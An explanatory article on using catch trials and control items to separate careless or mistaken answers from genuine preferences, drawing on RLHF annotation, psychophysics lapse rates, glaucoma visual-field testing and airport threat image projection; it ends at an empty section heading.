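# Catch trials and control items for separating annotator mistakes from genuine preferences

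## What control items measure, and why preferences make them hard to use

Control items are questions that researchers place among ordinary ones to assess the person answering. Vision scientists, pollsters, economists and companies that pay people to label data for AI systems all use them. Most control items are questions that anyone paying attention should get right, so a wrong answer suggests a mistake. This works well when the ordinary questions also have right answers, but it is harder when they ask what a person likes, because a preference can't be marked wrong.

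Suppose an annotator (anyone who answers, rates or labels items) is comparing pairs of chatbot replies and picking the better one in each. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how annotators disagree about length with a real pair of replies to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. The longer reply goes through a list of factors in 356 words, while the shorter one says in 53 words that it comes down to personal preference. Suppose that most annotators pick the short reply and this one picks the long one. The annotator may have misclicked, thought the task was to find the more thorough reply, stopped reading an hour ago and started clicking at random, or simply preferred more detail. The dataset records the same vote in every case.

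The necklace pair is a target item, an item whose answer the researcher wants to learn. A known-answer item is a control item with a correct answer that the researcher fixes in advance. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes one from its data collection. The prompt asks for an essay for a high school science project, and only one of the replies is an essay, while the others concern a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Perception researchers call such items catch trials, survey researchers call them attention checks, and on crowdsourcing platforms they are called gold questions. The other type of control item is the repeated item, a target item that the same annotator sees twice. If the annotator sees the necklace pair again an hour later and now picks the short reply, at least one of the two answers came from something other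 than a settled taste.

### Kinds of wrong answer

Research on human error has long separated failures of execution from failures of planning. In the psychologist James Reason's scheme, which appears in *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts*, slips and lapses happen when a sound plan is carried out badly, and mistakes happen when the plan itself is faulty. The outcome often looks the same. *Reducing number entry errors* gives the example of a number with a stray full stop. The typist may have hit the key by accident, believed that a full stop at the end was harmless, or wanted to hide the true figure.

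The useful categories for annotators are a little different. In work on control items, a lapse is an answer that the annotator gives without regard to the content, usually out of fatigue or haste. An annotator who misunderstands the task reads the content but answers a different question from the one the researcher meant. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Each may apply their own reading with perfect consistency.

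Lack of skill is a separate problem, in which the annotator understands the question and tries to answer it but cannot. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a large-scale project to curate comparisons, reports pairs in which people without expertise in the subject could not easily tell which reply was better. Such pairs are common in mathematics and programming.

Some annotators have no opinion to report. Pollsters have studied this by asking about things that do not exist. In one experiment, recounted by HuffPost, 24 percent of respondents gave an opinion on an invented "Public Affairs Act", but only 4 percent did when interviewers also offered the option "haven't thought much about this issue". *Fictitious issues revisited* found that respondents work out what the question probably means and answer that, rather than making a "mental coin flip", so these answers differ from lapses. Chatbot data also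 includes annotators without stable opinions, and their answers need not be random either.

Finally, a minority preference is not an error. Zhang, Milli and colleagues imagine a user who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one about healing taking time. Judged one label at a time, whichever group is smaller in a given pool of annotators will seem to keep getting the answer wrong.

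Disagreement of this sort is common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair, and found diverging preferences in about 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. They attribute most of it to taste or vague prompts, because more than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified request. But the researchers judged which causes were plausible by reading the pairs, without going back to the annotators. If a bored annotator clicked at random on a pair that also differed in length, the analysis would probably have attributed the disagreement to taste.

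*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, classes both preferences and errors as "annotator factors" and also distinguishes systematic from random variation. The second distinction matters for control items because lapses cause random variation, while misunderstandings and minority preferences both shift an annotator's answers consistently in one direction. Consistency alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a misunderstanding from a minority preference.

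### The considered-or-lapse model

The simplest way to put numbers on this is to assume that each answer is either considered or a lapse. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use such a model for comparisons of chatbot replies. With some probability the annotator judges the pair carefully; otherwise the annotator flips a coin. Write λ for the lapse rate, the share of answers that are lapses, and p for the probability that a careful annotator drawn from the population prefers reply A. Then

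probability that the label favours A = (1 − λ)p + λ/2.

On a known-answer item whose correct answer is A, every careful annotator picks A, so p equals 1 and the chance of an error is λ/2. The lapse rate is halved because a random click between two options is right half the time, so an annotator who lapses on 20 percent of items makes errors on only 10 percent. This error rate is the flip rate, ε, the probability that a recorded two-way choice is the opposite of the one the annotator would make with care. With four options, as in the science essay test, a random click is wrong three times in four, and the same 20 percent lapse rate would produce a 15 percent error rate. A slip of the finger after careful reading always produces an error, so slips add to the flip rate in full. Perception researchers include the same lapse rate in the psychometric function, their curve relating the strength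 of a stimulus to an observer's answers.

Suppose that many annotators judge the necklace pair and 23 percent of the labels favour the long reply. This could happen if nobody lapses and 23 percent of annotators like detail, or if nobody likes detail and annotators lapse 46 percent of the time. The labels alone cannot settle which is true, but control items help because they provide a separate estimate of the lapse rate, λ. If that estimate is 10 percent, the formula gives p = (0.23 − 0.05)/0.90, or 20 percent. Out of every 100 labels, 18 are then sincere votes for the long reply and 5 are coin flips that landed on it, though the calculation cannot identify which 5.

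If only 2 percent of careful annotators preferred the long reply, the same lapse rate would still produce 5 stray votes for it per 100 labels, against roughly 2 sincere ones, so most votes for it would come from people who were not reading. How far to trust an unusual answer therefore depends on how common the preference is, which is what the researcher set out to learn.

When careful annotators split evenly on a pair, p is one half and the formula gives one half whatever the value of λ, so careful and careless annotators are statistically indistinguishable. Liu and colleagues calculated how many ordinary labels an expert would need to inspect per annotator to separate careful from careless work with reasonable confidence. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, where most pairs were close, the expert would need between 100 and 500 labels, even if the true preference probabilities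 were known.

### How much a handful of control items can show

Known-answer items are far more informative one by one, but annotators see few of them. Say that an annotator gets 2 of 20 wrong. The estimated error rate is 10 percent. The usual textbook margin, built on a normal curve around that estimate, would run from −3 to 23 percent, and a negative error rate is nonsense. Statisticians prefer the Wilson interval for small counts, which asks what true error rates would make the observed result unsurprising. For an observed share p̂ in n items it is

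(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With 2 errors in 20 it runs from about 3 percent to 30 percent. Doubling both ends to get the lapse rate gives about 6 to 60 percent, a range that takes in a conscientious annotator having an ordinary day and one who clicks blindly more often than not. A perfect score on 20 items still leaves room for a true error rate of up to 16 percent. Ten times the data narrows things considerably, since 20 errors in 200 items give an interval of 7 to 15 percent, but an annotator who answers 200 control items has spent a good deal of paid time telling the researcher nothing about the targets. Pooling the control items of many annotators gives a precise average at lower cost, and gives up on saying who is careless.

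### Comparisons in the training of chatbots

The comparisons in the necklace example are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people are predicted to prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as a substitute for a reward formula that an engineer would otherwise write by hand. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its replies earn high scores from the reward model. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

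A reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from a language model with a small extra output layer, and train it on pairs in which an annotator has chosen one reply and rejected the other. It then scores replies in place of the annotators, who could not judge every reply that a language model produces during training. As Lambert notes, the chosen reply need not be correct, because the annotator only found it better than the alternative.

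To get from choices to scores, developers mostly rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If replies A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

probability that the annotator prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A lead of one point gives reply A a 73 percent chance of being chosen, and a lead of three points gives it 95 percent. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Kaufmann and colleagues read the formula as a model of a noisy human labeller, whose choices often go against the higher score when two replies are close but rarely do so when the gap is large. Lapses, in which an annotator chooses at random, are equally likely at any gap. At a lead of six points, the formula predicts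 about one choice in 400 against the higher score, whereas an annotator who lapses 10 percent of the time would still make about one in 20.

### The transfer assumption

Using control items to correct or interpret other answers requires the transfer assumption, which is that errors occur at the same rate and in the same way on control items as on target items. The necklace calculation relied on it when applying a 10 percent lapse rate from one set of items to another. Liu and colleagues also rely on a version of it, holding the probability of careful judgement constant across all pairs, which they present as a simplification.

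The assumption is weaker for preferences because a known-answer item has to be clear-cut, and a preference worth asking about often is not. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of AI models that grade text, built attention checks out of replies that deserved low ratings. Average accuracy on these checks in the final dataset was above 97 percent, partly because the team had removed annotators who failed repeatedly and had others redo their work. On the ordinary pairs in MultiPref, annotators agreed only modestly, at 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two figures come from different people doing different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, items that nearly everyone gets right are limited evidence of how annotators behave on items where people disagree.

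An annotator can pick out the science essay from a text about a cruise, a recipe and a joke after a glance at each. Comparing two competent essays requires reading both, so someone who skims may pass the easy test every time and still guess on the essays. For the same reason, easy items don't reveal a lack of skill or the absence of an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues report that annotators who pass attention checks and do well on unambiguous items still give inconsistent ratings on other items. An error rate from clear-cut items is therefore better read as an estimate of gross inattention, and it is probably too low for harder material.

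If control items are written to resemble the targets, they may no longer have a known correct answer. Lambert contrasts the question of who is president of the United States with a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A researcher could designate one poem as correct and use the pair as a check, but annotators who failed it might just have different taste. This can happen even with the science essay. Zhang, Milli and colleagues told their annotators to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences", and an annotator who enjoyed the joke more than the essay could fail the test by following that instruction. This is presumably rare, but it shows that the answer key depends on an unstated rule that a reply must first of all be relevant. Such rules become more contestable as the replies get closer in quality.

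Repeated items need no answer key, which is why Liu and colleagues favour them for preference data. They are taken from the target items, so the two don't differ in difficulty. But a changed answer may come from a careful annotator who finds the two replies almost equally good, and Liu and colleagues have to add a separate term to their model for such disagreement. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "thorough" will pick the long reply about necklaces both times, and so will one who loves detail.

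## Catch trials in perception experiments and eye tests

Control items are easiest to use in perception research, because the experimenter produces the stimulus and knows the right answer on every trial. Observers, the field's term for annotators, look for faint lights or compare the pitch of two tones so that the experimenter can find how weak the light or how small the difference can get before they can no longer detect it. Their answers also depend on attention and willingness to guess, which researchers try to measure separately with catch trials.

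### Blank trials and easy trials

On a blank trial the experimenter shows nothing, so any report of a stimulus is false. On an easy trial the stimulus is strong enough that anyone paying attention should notice it, so a miss suggests a lapse. German psychologists used blank trials of a kind in the nineteenth century, when they pressed two compass points against the skin to find how far apart the points had to be before a person felt two. Sometimes they pressed only one point, and people often reported two anyway.

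Blank trials allow a simple correction for guessing. Suppose an observer says "yes" on 20 percent of blank trials and on 60 percent of trials with a faint flash. If the observer really sees the flash on a share s of trials and guesses "yes" on 20 percent of the rest, then 0.60 = s + 0.20(1 − s), and s is 50 percent. In general

s = (p − g) / (1 − g),

where p is the share of "yes" answers when there is a flash and g is the share when there is none. Statisticians know this as Abbott's formula, after an entomologist who used it in 1925 to allow for insects that would have died without any insecticide.

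The correction counts every "yes" on a blank trial as a blind guess. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s, offers another explanation. The nervous system is noisy, so a blank trial can produce a faint impression of light, and the observer needs a criterion for how strong an impression must be before reporting it. Someone with a low criterion will make many false reports without guessing blindly. The criterion also changes with circumstances, such as the proportion of blank trials. An error on a control item can therefore be a sincere answer from a person with an unusual criterion.

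Many experiments prevent observers from saying "yes" too readily by showing a flash in one of two intervals and requiring the observer to pick which one. The experimenter then knows in advance that a guess will be right half the time.

### The psychometric function

Plotting the share of correct answers against the strength of the stimulus usually gives an S-shaped curve. Wichmann and Hill (2001), whose article set the standard method for fitting such curves, write it as

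ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x).

Here x is the strength of the stimulus and ψ(x) is the probability of a correct answer, or of a "yes" when the observer only reports whether a stimulus was there. The guess rate, γ, is the floor of the curve. It equals one half when there are two options to choose from, and in a yes/no task it is the share of "yes" answers on blank trials. The lapse rate, λ, is the distance between the top of the curve and 100 percent. F(x) rises from 0 to 1 as the stimulus gets stronger and describes the sense organ itself, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. *Fitting the psychometric function* treats the formula as an extension of Abbott's, and if λ is zero, solving it for F gives the correction for guessing.

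In a two-choice task with γ at 0.5 and λ at 0.02, the curve starts at 50 percent correct, levels off at 98 percent, and passes through 74 percent where F is one half. Wichmann and Hill call the stimulus at that halfway point the threshold, and the steepness of F there the slope.

Here λ counts only the wrong answers at the ceiling, whereas in the considered-or-lapse model it counted every blind answer, right or wrong. If an inattentive observer guesses right half the time, a λ of 2 percent means that the observer was inattentive on 4 percent of trials. An observer who blinks has to guess, but a missed response deadline is always marked wrong, so if every lapse were a missed deadline, a λ of 2 percent would mean lapses on 2 percent of trials.

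### What one blink can do to a curve

For a long time, researchers commonly fixed λ at zero, assuming that observers never lapse. Wichmann and Hill show the danger with an imaginary observer who completes six blocks of 50 trials, each block at a different stimulus strength. The observer has made no errors at the highest strength and has one trial left there. Before that trial, the fitted threshold is about 1.45 in stimulus units, and the slope is 1.045. The observer then blinks on the last trial and guesses wrong.

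If λ is fixed at zero, that one answer in 300 cuts the slope almost in half, to 0.560, and lowers the threshold to about 1.36. (The article prints 2.604 for the new curve's position parameter, but its slope figure requires 1.604, so this is presumably a misprint.) If λ is fitted too, it comes out at 1.4 percent, with the slope at 1.062 and the threshold at about 1.42, both close to their original values.

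This happens because the fitting procedure chooses the curve that makes the recorded answers most probable. On the original curve, with a ceiling of 100 percent, the chance of an error at the highest strength was about three in a quadrillion, so a single error there affects the fit more than many ordinary answers do. With the ceiling fixed, the procedure can make that error more probable only by flattening the curve, which then fits the other 299 answers worse. Letting λ rise to 1.4 percent makes an occasional error at the highest strength unsurprising.

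That example puts the lapse where it does the most harm. To test more typical experiments, Wichmann and Hill simulated 672,000 data sets, varying the placement of the stimuli, the number of trials (from 120 to 960) and the true λ (from 0 to 5 percent). When they fixed λ at zero, the fits underestimated the slope by up to 30 percent. The underestimates were worst in designs with stimuli near the ceiling, but even a design that stayed below 80 percent correct gave biased thresholds.

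Collecting more trials shrank the margin of error but not the bias, so with 960 trials the true value was often outside the 95 percent interval. Fixing λ at a small positive number worked only when the guess was within about one percentage point of the truth, and one of the two researchers had seen fitted values from 0 to 5 percent in a single observer's data. They recommended letting λ vary between 0 and 6 percent. Fits done this way were "essentially unbiased" from 480 trials upwards.

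Prins (2012) repeated the simulations in *The psychometric function* and found that fixing λ at zero did cause the bias that Wichmann and Hill had reported, but that freeing it did not remove the bias from either the threshold or the slope. Prins adds in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate* that the remaining bias was worst when an adaptive procedure chose the stimuli. Such procedures use earlier answers to pick the next stimulus and tend to concentrate trials near the threshold, leaving few near the ceiling.

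In *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a demonstration from the widely used fitting program Palamedes Toolbox, a simulated observer who never lapses completes 3,000 trials at five stimulus strengths. The strongest stimulus should produce only about 87 percent correct answers. The most probable curve has a lapse rate (λ) of 6.6 percent, but curves with a λ of 0 or 10 percent fit about equally well, because all three are nearly identical over the tested range and separate only above it. The 3,000 trials therefore added little to the program's starting assumptions about λ.

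The remedy is to add easy catch trials, called "free trials" in Palamedes. An error on one of these is almost certainly a lapse, so it helps estimate λ and little else. By the Wilson formula, two errors in 100 such trials would place λ between 0.6 and 7 percent, a wide range but still a better estimate than the 3,000 trials gave. Too many catch trials waste the observer's time, however. Prins's adaptive procedure, psi-marginal, inserts a trial near the ceiling only when that would most improve the estimate of the threshold or slope.

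Prins seems to have the stronger argument on the point that matters for control items. Freeing λ lets a fit use evidence about lapses, but it can't supply that evidence. Wichmann and Hill acknowledged that their fitted λ is a poor estimate of how often a person really lapses. Lapses are rare, and most of them happen on trials that were hard anyway, where they look like any other error. This did not worry them: "as psychophysicists we are not interested in lapses". A researcher who wants to know how careful an annotator was does need to measure lapses, and can't use λ from a curve fitted for another purpose.

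### How often people miss easy trials

Trained adults rarely have a lapse rate (λ) as high as 5 percent, and Wichmann and Hill suggest that an observer above 6 percent needs "extra encouragement or, possibly, replacement". Children's rates can be much higher. *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes a study in which 350 schoolchildren aged 7 to 12 had to distinguish tones by pitch. They got 19 percent of the easy catch trials wrong, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so some children were nearly as reliable as adults and others were close to guessing. If the task offered two answers and the errors came from random guesses, the average child was not attending on 38 percent of trials.

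Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysics with children*, studied how such lapses affect thresholds. They asked 70 children aged 6 to 9 and 19 adults which of two patterns of moving dots was faster, and included 16 easy catch trials in each of three procedures. The youngest children made the most errors on these trials and the adults the fewest, but 52 percent of all participants made none. But a perfect score on 16 trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to 19 percent, the same as the average among the schoolchildren in the pitch study. The measure is also coarse, because one error in 16 implies a lapse rate of 12.5 percent and two imply 25 percent.

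Inattention makes children's senses look duller than they are. Manning and colleagues tested whether it could explain the whole difference between children and adults by simulating a child with a known threshold and making it lapse more and more often. When the simulated child lapsed on a quarter of trials, the threshold estimated by fitting a full curve rose by about 0.2 degrees per second. The measured gap between the youngest children and the adults was 0.8 degrees per second. Lapses at that rate would account for about a quarter of the gap, and the rest probably reflects a real difference in vision. Some quicker methods of estimating the threshold were much more sensitive to lapses.

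Manning and colleagues note that a child may miss a catch trial because they found the whole task extremely difficult, forgot which answer went with which pattern, or lost interest altogether. All the children had to get four easy practice trials right in a row before starting, so a complete misunderstanding is unlikely, but a child could still have forgotten the rule later.

### Lapses as exploration or disengagement

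Accuracy that levels off below 100 percent shows that errors persist when the stimulus is strong, but not that momentary inattention causes them, as the word "lapse" suggests. Rats and mice have been useful for studying the causes because they make such errors often, on 10 to 20 percent of trials in some experiments, and will complete many thousands of trials.

Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, trained rats to judge whether a one-second series of clicks, flashes or both was faster or slower than 12.5 per second. The rats got a drop of water for going right after a fast series or left after a slow one. They lapsed on 21 percent of trials with clicks alone and 17 percent with flashes alone, but on only 6 percent with both.

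The researchers tested whether two signals reduce lapses simply by holding a rat's attention better than one. They mixed in trials where the flashes always came at 12 per second, so close to the boundary that they were almost no help. These trials were as eye-catching as the others, and a rat could not tell them apart without attending to the flashes. If inattention caused the lapses, they should have been equally common on both kinds of trial, but the rats lapsed more often when the flashes were uninformative.

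Pisupati and colleagues favour exploration as the explanation for lapses. An animal that isn't certain how much reward each choice gives will sometimes try the one that looks worse, in case it has the rules wrong or they have changed. The less certain the animal is, the more useful exploring becomes. Pisupati and colleagues tested this by changing the rewards. When they increased the water on the right by half, the rats lapsed less often after fast series but no less often after slow ones. When they reduced it for another group, the rats lapsed more often after fast series, and again nothing changed after slow ones. An inattentive rat doesn't know whether the series was fast or slow, so a change in how it guesses should affect lapses after both. Slips of the paw should not depend on the reward at all. Each test used only three rats, although the results fitted the prediction closely.

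A study of monkeys provides independent support. *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* compared 147 sessions and found that monkeys learned more from their rewards in sessions where they lapsed more (a correlation of 0.44), the opposite of what we would expect if they were tired or bored.

About 6 percent of trials in the rat reward experiments were "sure bets", in which a lamp lit up on the side where the water was. The rats went to the wrong side on roughly 1 percent of these or fewer, whatever the rewards. If the researchers had used the sure bets as catch trials, they would have concluded that their rats almost never lapsed, even though the same rats made many errors on the fastest and slowest series. The sure bets were easy in a different way from those series, because they left nothing to judge. The transfer assumption therefore failed for these rats, although Palamedes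 calls it "usually a fair assumption" that a person lapses equally often in every condition.

Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, questioned another standard assumption, that each lapse is independent of the last. They analysed the choices of 37 mice that turned a wheel to show which side of a screen a striped pattern was on. They used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which the animal is always in one of a few states that can't be observed directly, each with its own way of choosing. From the sequence of choices, they estimated when the animal switched states. For every mouse, a model with three states predicted new choices better than one with independent lapses, by 2.8 percentage points on average.

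Most of the mice had an engaged state, in which they followed the stimulus, and two biased states, in which they leaned left or right whatever was on the screen. The states lasted for tens to hundreds of trials. One mouse was right on 80 percent of trials overall. It was engaged about two thirds of the time and was right on 90 percent of those trials, compared with about 60 percent in its biased states. Its errors on easy trials came mostly in runs. Ashwood and colleagues show that an ordinary psychometric curve would not reveal this, because independent lapses and long spells of disengagement can produce identical curves.

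Some lapses may not be random. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* (Gupta, DePasquale and colleagues, 2024) studied 152 rats in a clicks task and found that on average 17 percent of lapses varied with what had happened on previous trials. The rats seem to have started each trial biased towards a side that had recently been rewarded, as if the odds kept changing. Strong evidence usually overcame this bias, but not always. These errors look random when averaged over many trials, but a researcher who knew the rat's recent history could partly predict them.

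These accounts are mostly compatible. A larger reward on the right might shorten the spells in which a rat favours the left, which would produce the one-sided change that Pisupati and colleagues saw. Spells alone explain the results with uninformative flashes less well, because those trials were mixed in at random and a rat could not have changed state just in time for them. But the mice still paid some attention to the stimulus in their biased states, so clearer evidence might have prevented some errors there too. It is uncertain how far any of this applies to people. Ashwood and colleagues fit their model to one human data set, but rats and mice have to discover the rules from rewards, whereas people can be told the rules and have less reason to explore.

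If human lapses also come in spells, the position of the control items matters as well as their number. Twenty catch trials at the start of a session give little evidence of whether an observer loses attention halfway through. A binomial margin of error assumes independent errors, so it will be too narrow when several catch trials fall within one spell. Spreading the trials across the session may also let the researcher discard a bad stretch and keep the rest of the person's answers.

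### Visual-field tests for glaucoma

The errors matter more when the observer is a patient. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and gradually removes parts of the visual field, often before the person notices. Eye clinics map the loss with automated perimetry. The patient looks at a fixed point inside a bowl or on a screen and presses a button when they see a small light anywhere around it. The machine varies the brightness at several dozen locations and estimates the faintest light the patient can see at each.

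Three sorts of catch trial traditionally accompany the test:

| Catch trial | What the machine does | What counts as an error | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | Presents no light | The patient presses | Pressing too readily |
| False negative | Presents a light much brighter than one the patient has already seen at that spot | The patient doesn't press | Inattention or fatigue |
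| Fixation loss | Presents a light in the eye's natural blind spot | The patient presses | The eye has wandered from the fixed point |

A false positive occurs when a patient presses the button when there is nothing to see. *The Influence of Patient Reliability on Visual Field Outcome* (Lee, Zulauf and Caprioli, 1994) notes that clinicians generally agree frequent false positives make measured sensitivities too high. This can hide a real loss. False negatives, by contrast, should make a healthy eye look damaged.

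Clinics have usually used these counts to judge whether the whole test is reliable. *Visual fields interpretation in glaucoma*, a guide for practitioners, lists the customary limits. More than 20 percent fixation losses generally means poor reliability, and false positives or false negatives above 20 to 30 percent make a test questionable. *Factors Associated With Visual Field Testing Reliability in Children With Glaucoma* covered 634 tests on patients aged 5 to 18. Nearly all the tests passed on false positives and false negatives, but only 54 percent passed on fixation and 51 percent on all three.

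The false-negative trial is the weak point because it assumes that a patient can easily see a light well above their threshold, meaning that the psychometric function F is practically 1 there. That is reasonable in a healthy part of the eye, but in a damaged part, sensitivity fluctuates from moment to moment and the curve is much flatter. If the catch trial uses a light 9 decibels brighter than the threshold (perimetry measures brightness in decibels) and F follows a cumulative normal curve with a spread of 2 decibels, an attentive patient would miss the light about three times in a million. With a spread of 7 decibels, which is quite possible where the damage is serious, the same patient would miss it one time in ten.

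In *False-negative responses in glaucoma perimetry*, Bengtsson and Heijl (2000) reviewed results from a standard test program to see whether false negatives measure the patient's performance or something else. They found that false negatives become more frequent as glaucoma advances. A patient with advanced glaucoma can therefore fail this check while following the clinic's instructions exactly. In the study of young patients, each line of vision lost on the letter chart was likewise associated with 0.6 percentage points more false negatives. Fixation losses can be similarly misleading, because advanced glaucoma can enlarge the blind spot.

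A strict cut-off on false negatives would therefore discard the sickest patients' results most often. In a clinical study, the remaining patients would look healthier than the group the researchers recruited, and the discarded tests would be recorded as failures of attention. In *Rate of false positive answers is the only reliable reliability parameter*, written as advice for the European Glaucoma Society, Bengtsson and Hoste (2008) conclude that clinicians can ignore false negatives in patients who already have field loss. For false positives, they recommend a limit of 15 percent, which about 95 percent of healthy people stay under, in place of an older limit they describe as arbitrary.

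False negatives also depend partly on how well the patient performs the test. *Influence of learning effect on reliability parameters and global indices* (Tiwari, Aishwarya and Bhale, 2018) tested 30 glaucoma patients three times within a week. The average false-negative rate fell from 13.7 to 6.3 percent, and the average false-positive rate fell from 11.1 to 2.4 percent. Glaucoma does not improve in a week, so the patients must have been getting better at taking the test. A patient can miss a bright light because of nerve damage or inexperience, and the count of misses does not distinguish between them. Misunderstanding may also play a part. Among the young patients, those whose main language was not English had a false-positive rate 1.2 percentage points higher than the others.

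Tests of depth perception have the same difficulty with "easy" stimuli. They show each eye a slightly shifted image, and a larger shift normally makes the depth easier to see. But if the shift is too large, the two images no longer fuse and the impression of depth disappears, and for some people this happens at fairly small shifts. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, simulated such observers. Methods that assume a larger shift is always easier overestimated their thresholds by more than 4,000 percent. Methods that allow for an upper limit reduced the typical error to below 5 percent, but some of them became much worse at detecting people who answered at random. With the traditional approach of testing a fixed set of stimuli, allowing for the limit raised the share of random responders who received a measurable threshold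 from about 1 percent to more than half. With Prins's psi-marginal procedure, the share was about 4 percent after 60 trials and almost zero after 120. Once a method allows for careful observers with unusual patterns of answers, it needs more data, or better-chosen data, to recognise careless ones.

Newer visual-field tests rely less on catch trials, partly to save time. Olsson, Bengtsson and colleagues (1997), in *An improved method to estimate frequency of false positive answers*, pointed out that a test has room for only a few catch trials, which makes the estimated rates inexact. In microperimetry, a related technique, blind-spot trials occur about once a minute, according to the review *Fundus-controlled perimetry (microperimetry)*. The now common SITA (Swedish Interactive Thresholding Algorithm) programs estimate false positives from the timing of the patient's presses. Nobody can react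 to a light within a few hundredths of a second, so a press that comes too early, or when no light has appeared for a while, counts as a false positive. Every ordinary trial then provides some evidence, and the test needs no blank trials. The fastest version, SITA Faster, has also dropped false-negative trials, and a camera that follows the eye can replace the blind-spot check.

Response times may also indicate attention. In *Response time and response time variability as indicators of response quality*, Ungewiss, Mallot and Schiefer (2021) examined whether slow or erratic presses could serve as a warning sign. They compared these measures with results from an unusually large share of catch trials, 25 percent of each kind. The 2012 edition of *Effective Perimetry*, a handbook from the manufacturer Zeiss, had already moved away from pass and fail, advising clinicians to place each test on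 a continuum from highly reliable to marginally informative.

The false-positive rate held up best against earlier criticism, but it now looks less useful too. In *False Positive Responses in Standard Automated Perimetry*, Heijl, Patella and colleagues gave 126 patients with confirmed or suspected glaucoma three versions of the SITA test on each of two visits. If false positives distort results, a patient whose false-positive rate differs between visits should also get different results. The association was weak except in severe glaucoma, and the researchers suggest revising the recommended limits for false positives. General height, a measure of how sensitive the whole field appears, was much more closely related to the results. Patients who press the button without seeing anything can produce a field that appears more sensitive than a human eye is likely to be, and clinicians can notice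 this in the ordinary answers without catch trials.

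## How the share of control items changes what observers report

Airport security screeners study X-ray images of bags for hours and almost never see a real bomb or gun. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), software that adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. Each fictional threat is a known-answer item that the screener sees during ordinary work. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussing it in 1964 for people who monitor radar.

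### Fictional threats in real luggage

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how the software adds fictional threats to between 1 and 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. If not, the bag goes for a further search. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, write that a screener who fails to react in time sees a message about the miss.

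The software records each fictional threat as a hit or a miss. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their score. Buser and colleagues examined whether the hit rate is reliable enough for such decisions, using 1.2 million fictional threats that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took roughly 100 threats per screener, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. Experts recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. In the last half-year, when most screeners caught nearly every threat and their scores were close together, reaching 0.8 took 324 threats, and more than four in five screeners had seen fewer.

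The researchers also compared the hit rates with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real banned items through security. Screeners whose hit rate on fictional threats was one standard deviation higher had almost 50 percent better odds of passing a covert test. But the screeners found 79 percent of the real items, a lower share than of the fictional ones. Some projected images are probably too easy, since screeners in an earlier study thought about a third of them looked unrealistic. The transfer assumption therefore works better here for ranking screeners than for estimating how many real threats they miss.

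Another weakness of the hit rate is that someone who pressed the button for every bag would score 100 percent. To rule this out, an airport would need to know how often screeners raise the alarm over harmless bags. The system that Buser and colleagues studied gave only a total count of rejected bags, and screeners reject many bags for other reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid.

### Sensitivity and criterion

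With both kinds of error, signal detection theory can put a number on the observer's criterion, c, which is higher when the observer needs more evidence to report a threat. It can also measure sensitivity, d′, which is how well the observer distinguishes bags with a threat from bags without one. If H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28.

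Suppose a screener catches 90 percent of threats and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of harmless bags. Then d′ is 2.56 and c is 0, so the screener favors neither response. A month later, the same screener catches 70 percent of threats and raises false alarms on 2 percent of harmless bags. The miss rate has tripled, but d′ is almost unchanged at 2.58, while c has risen to 0.76. The screener can still tell the bags apart about as well but now needs more evidence before raising an alarm. An airport that recorded only the hit rate would probably conclude that the screener had lost skill.

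### Why observers miss rare targets

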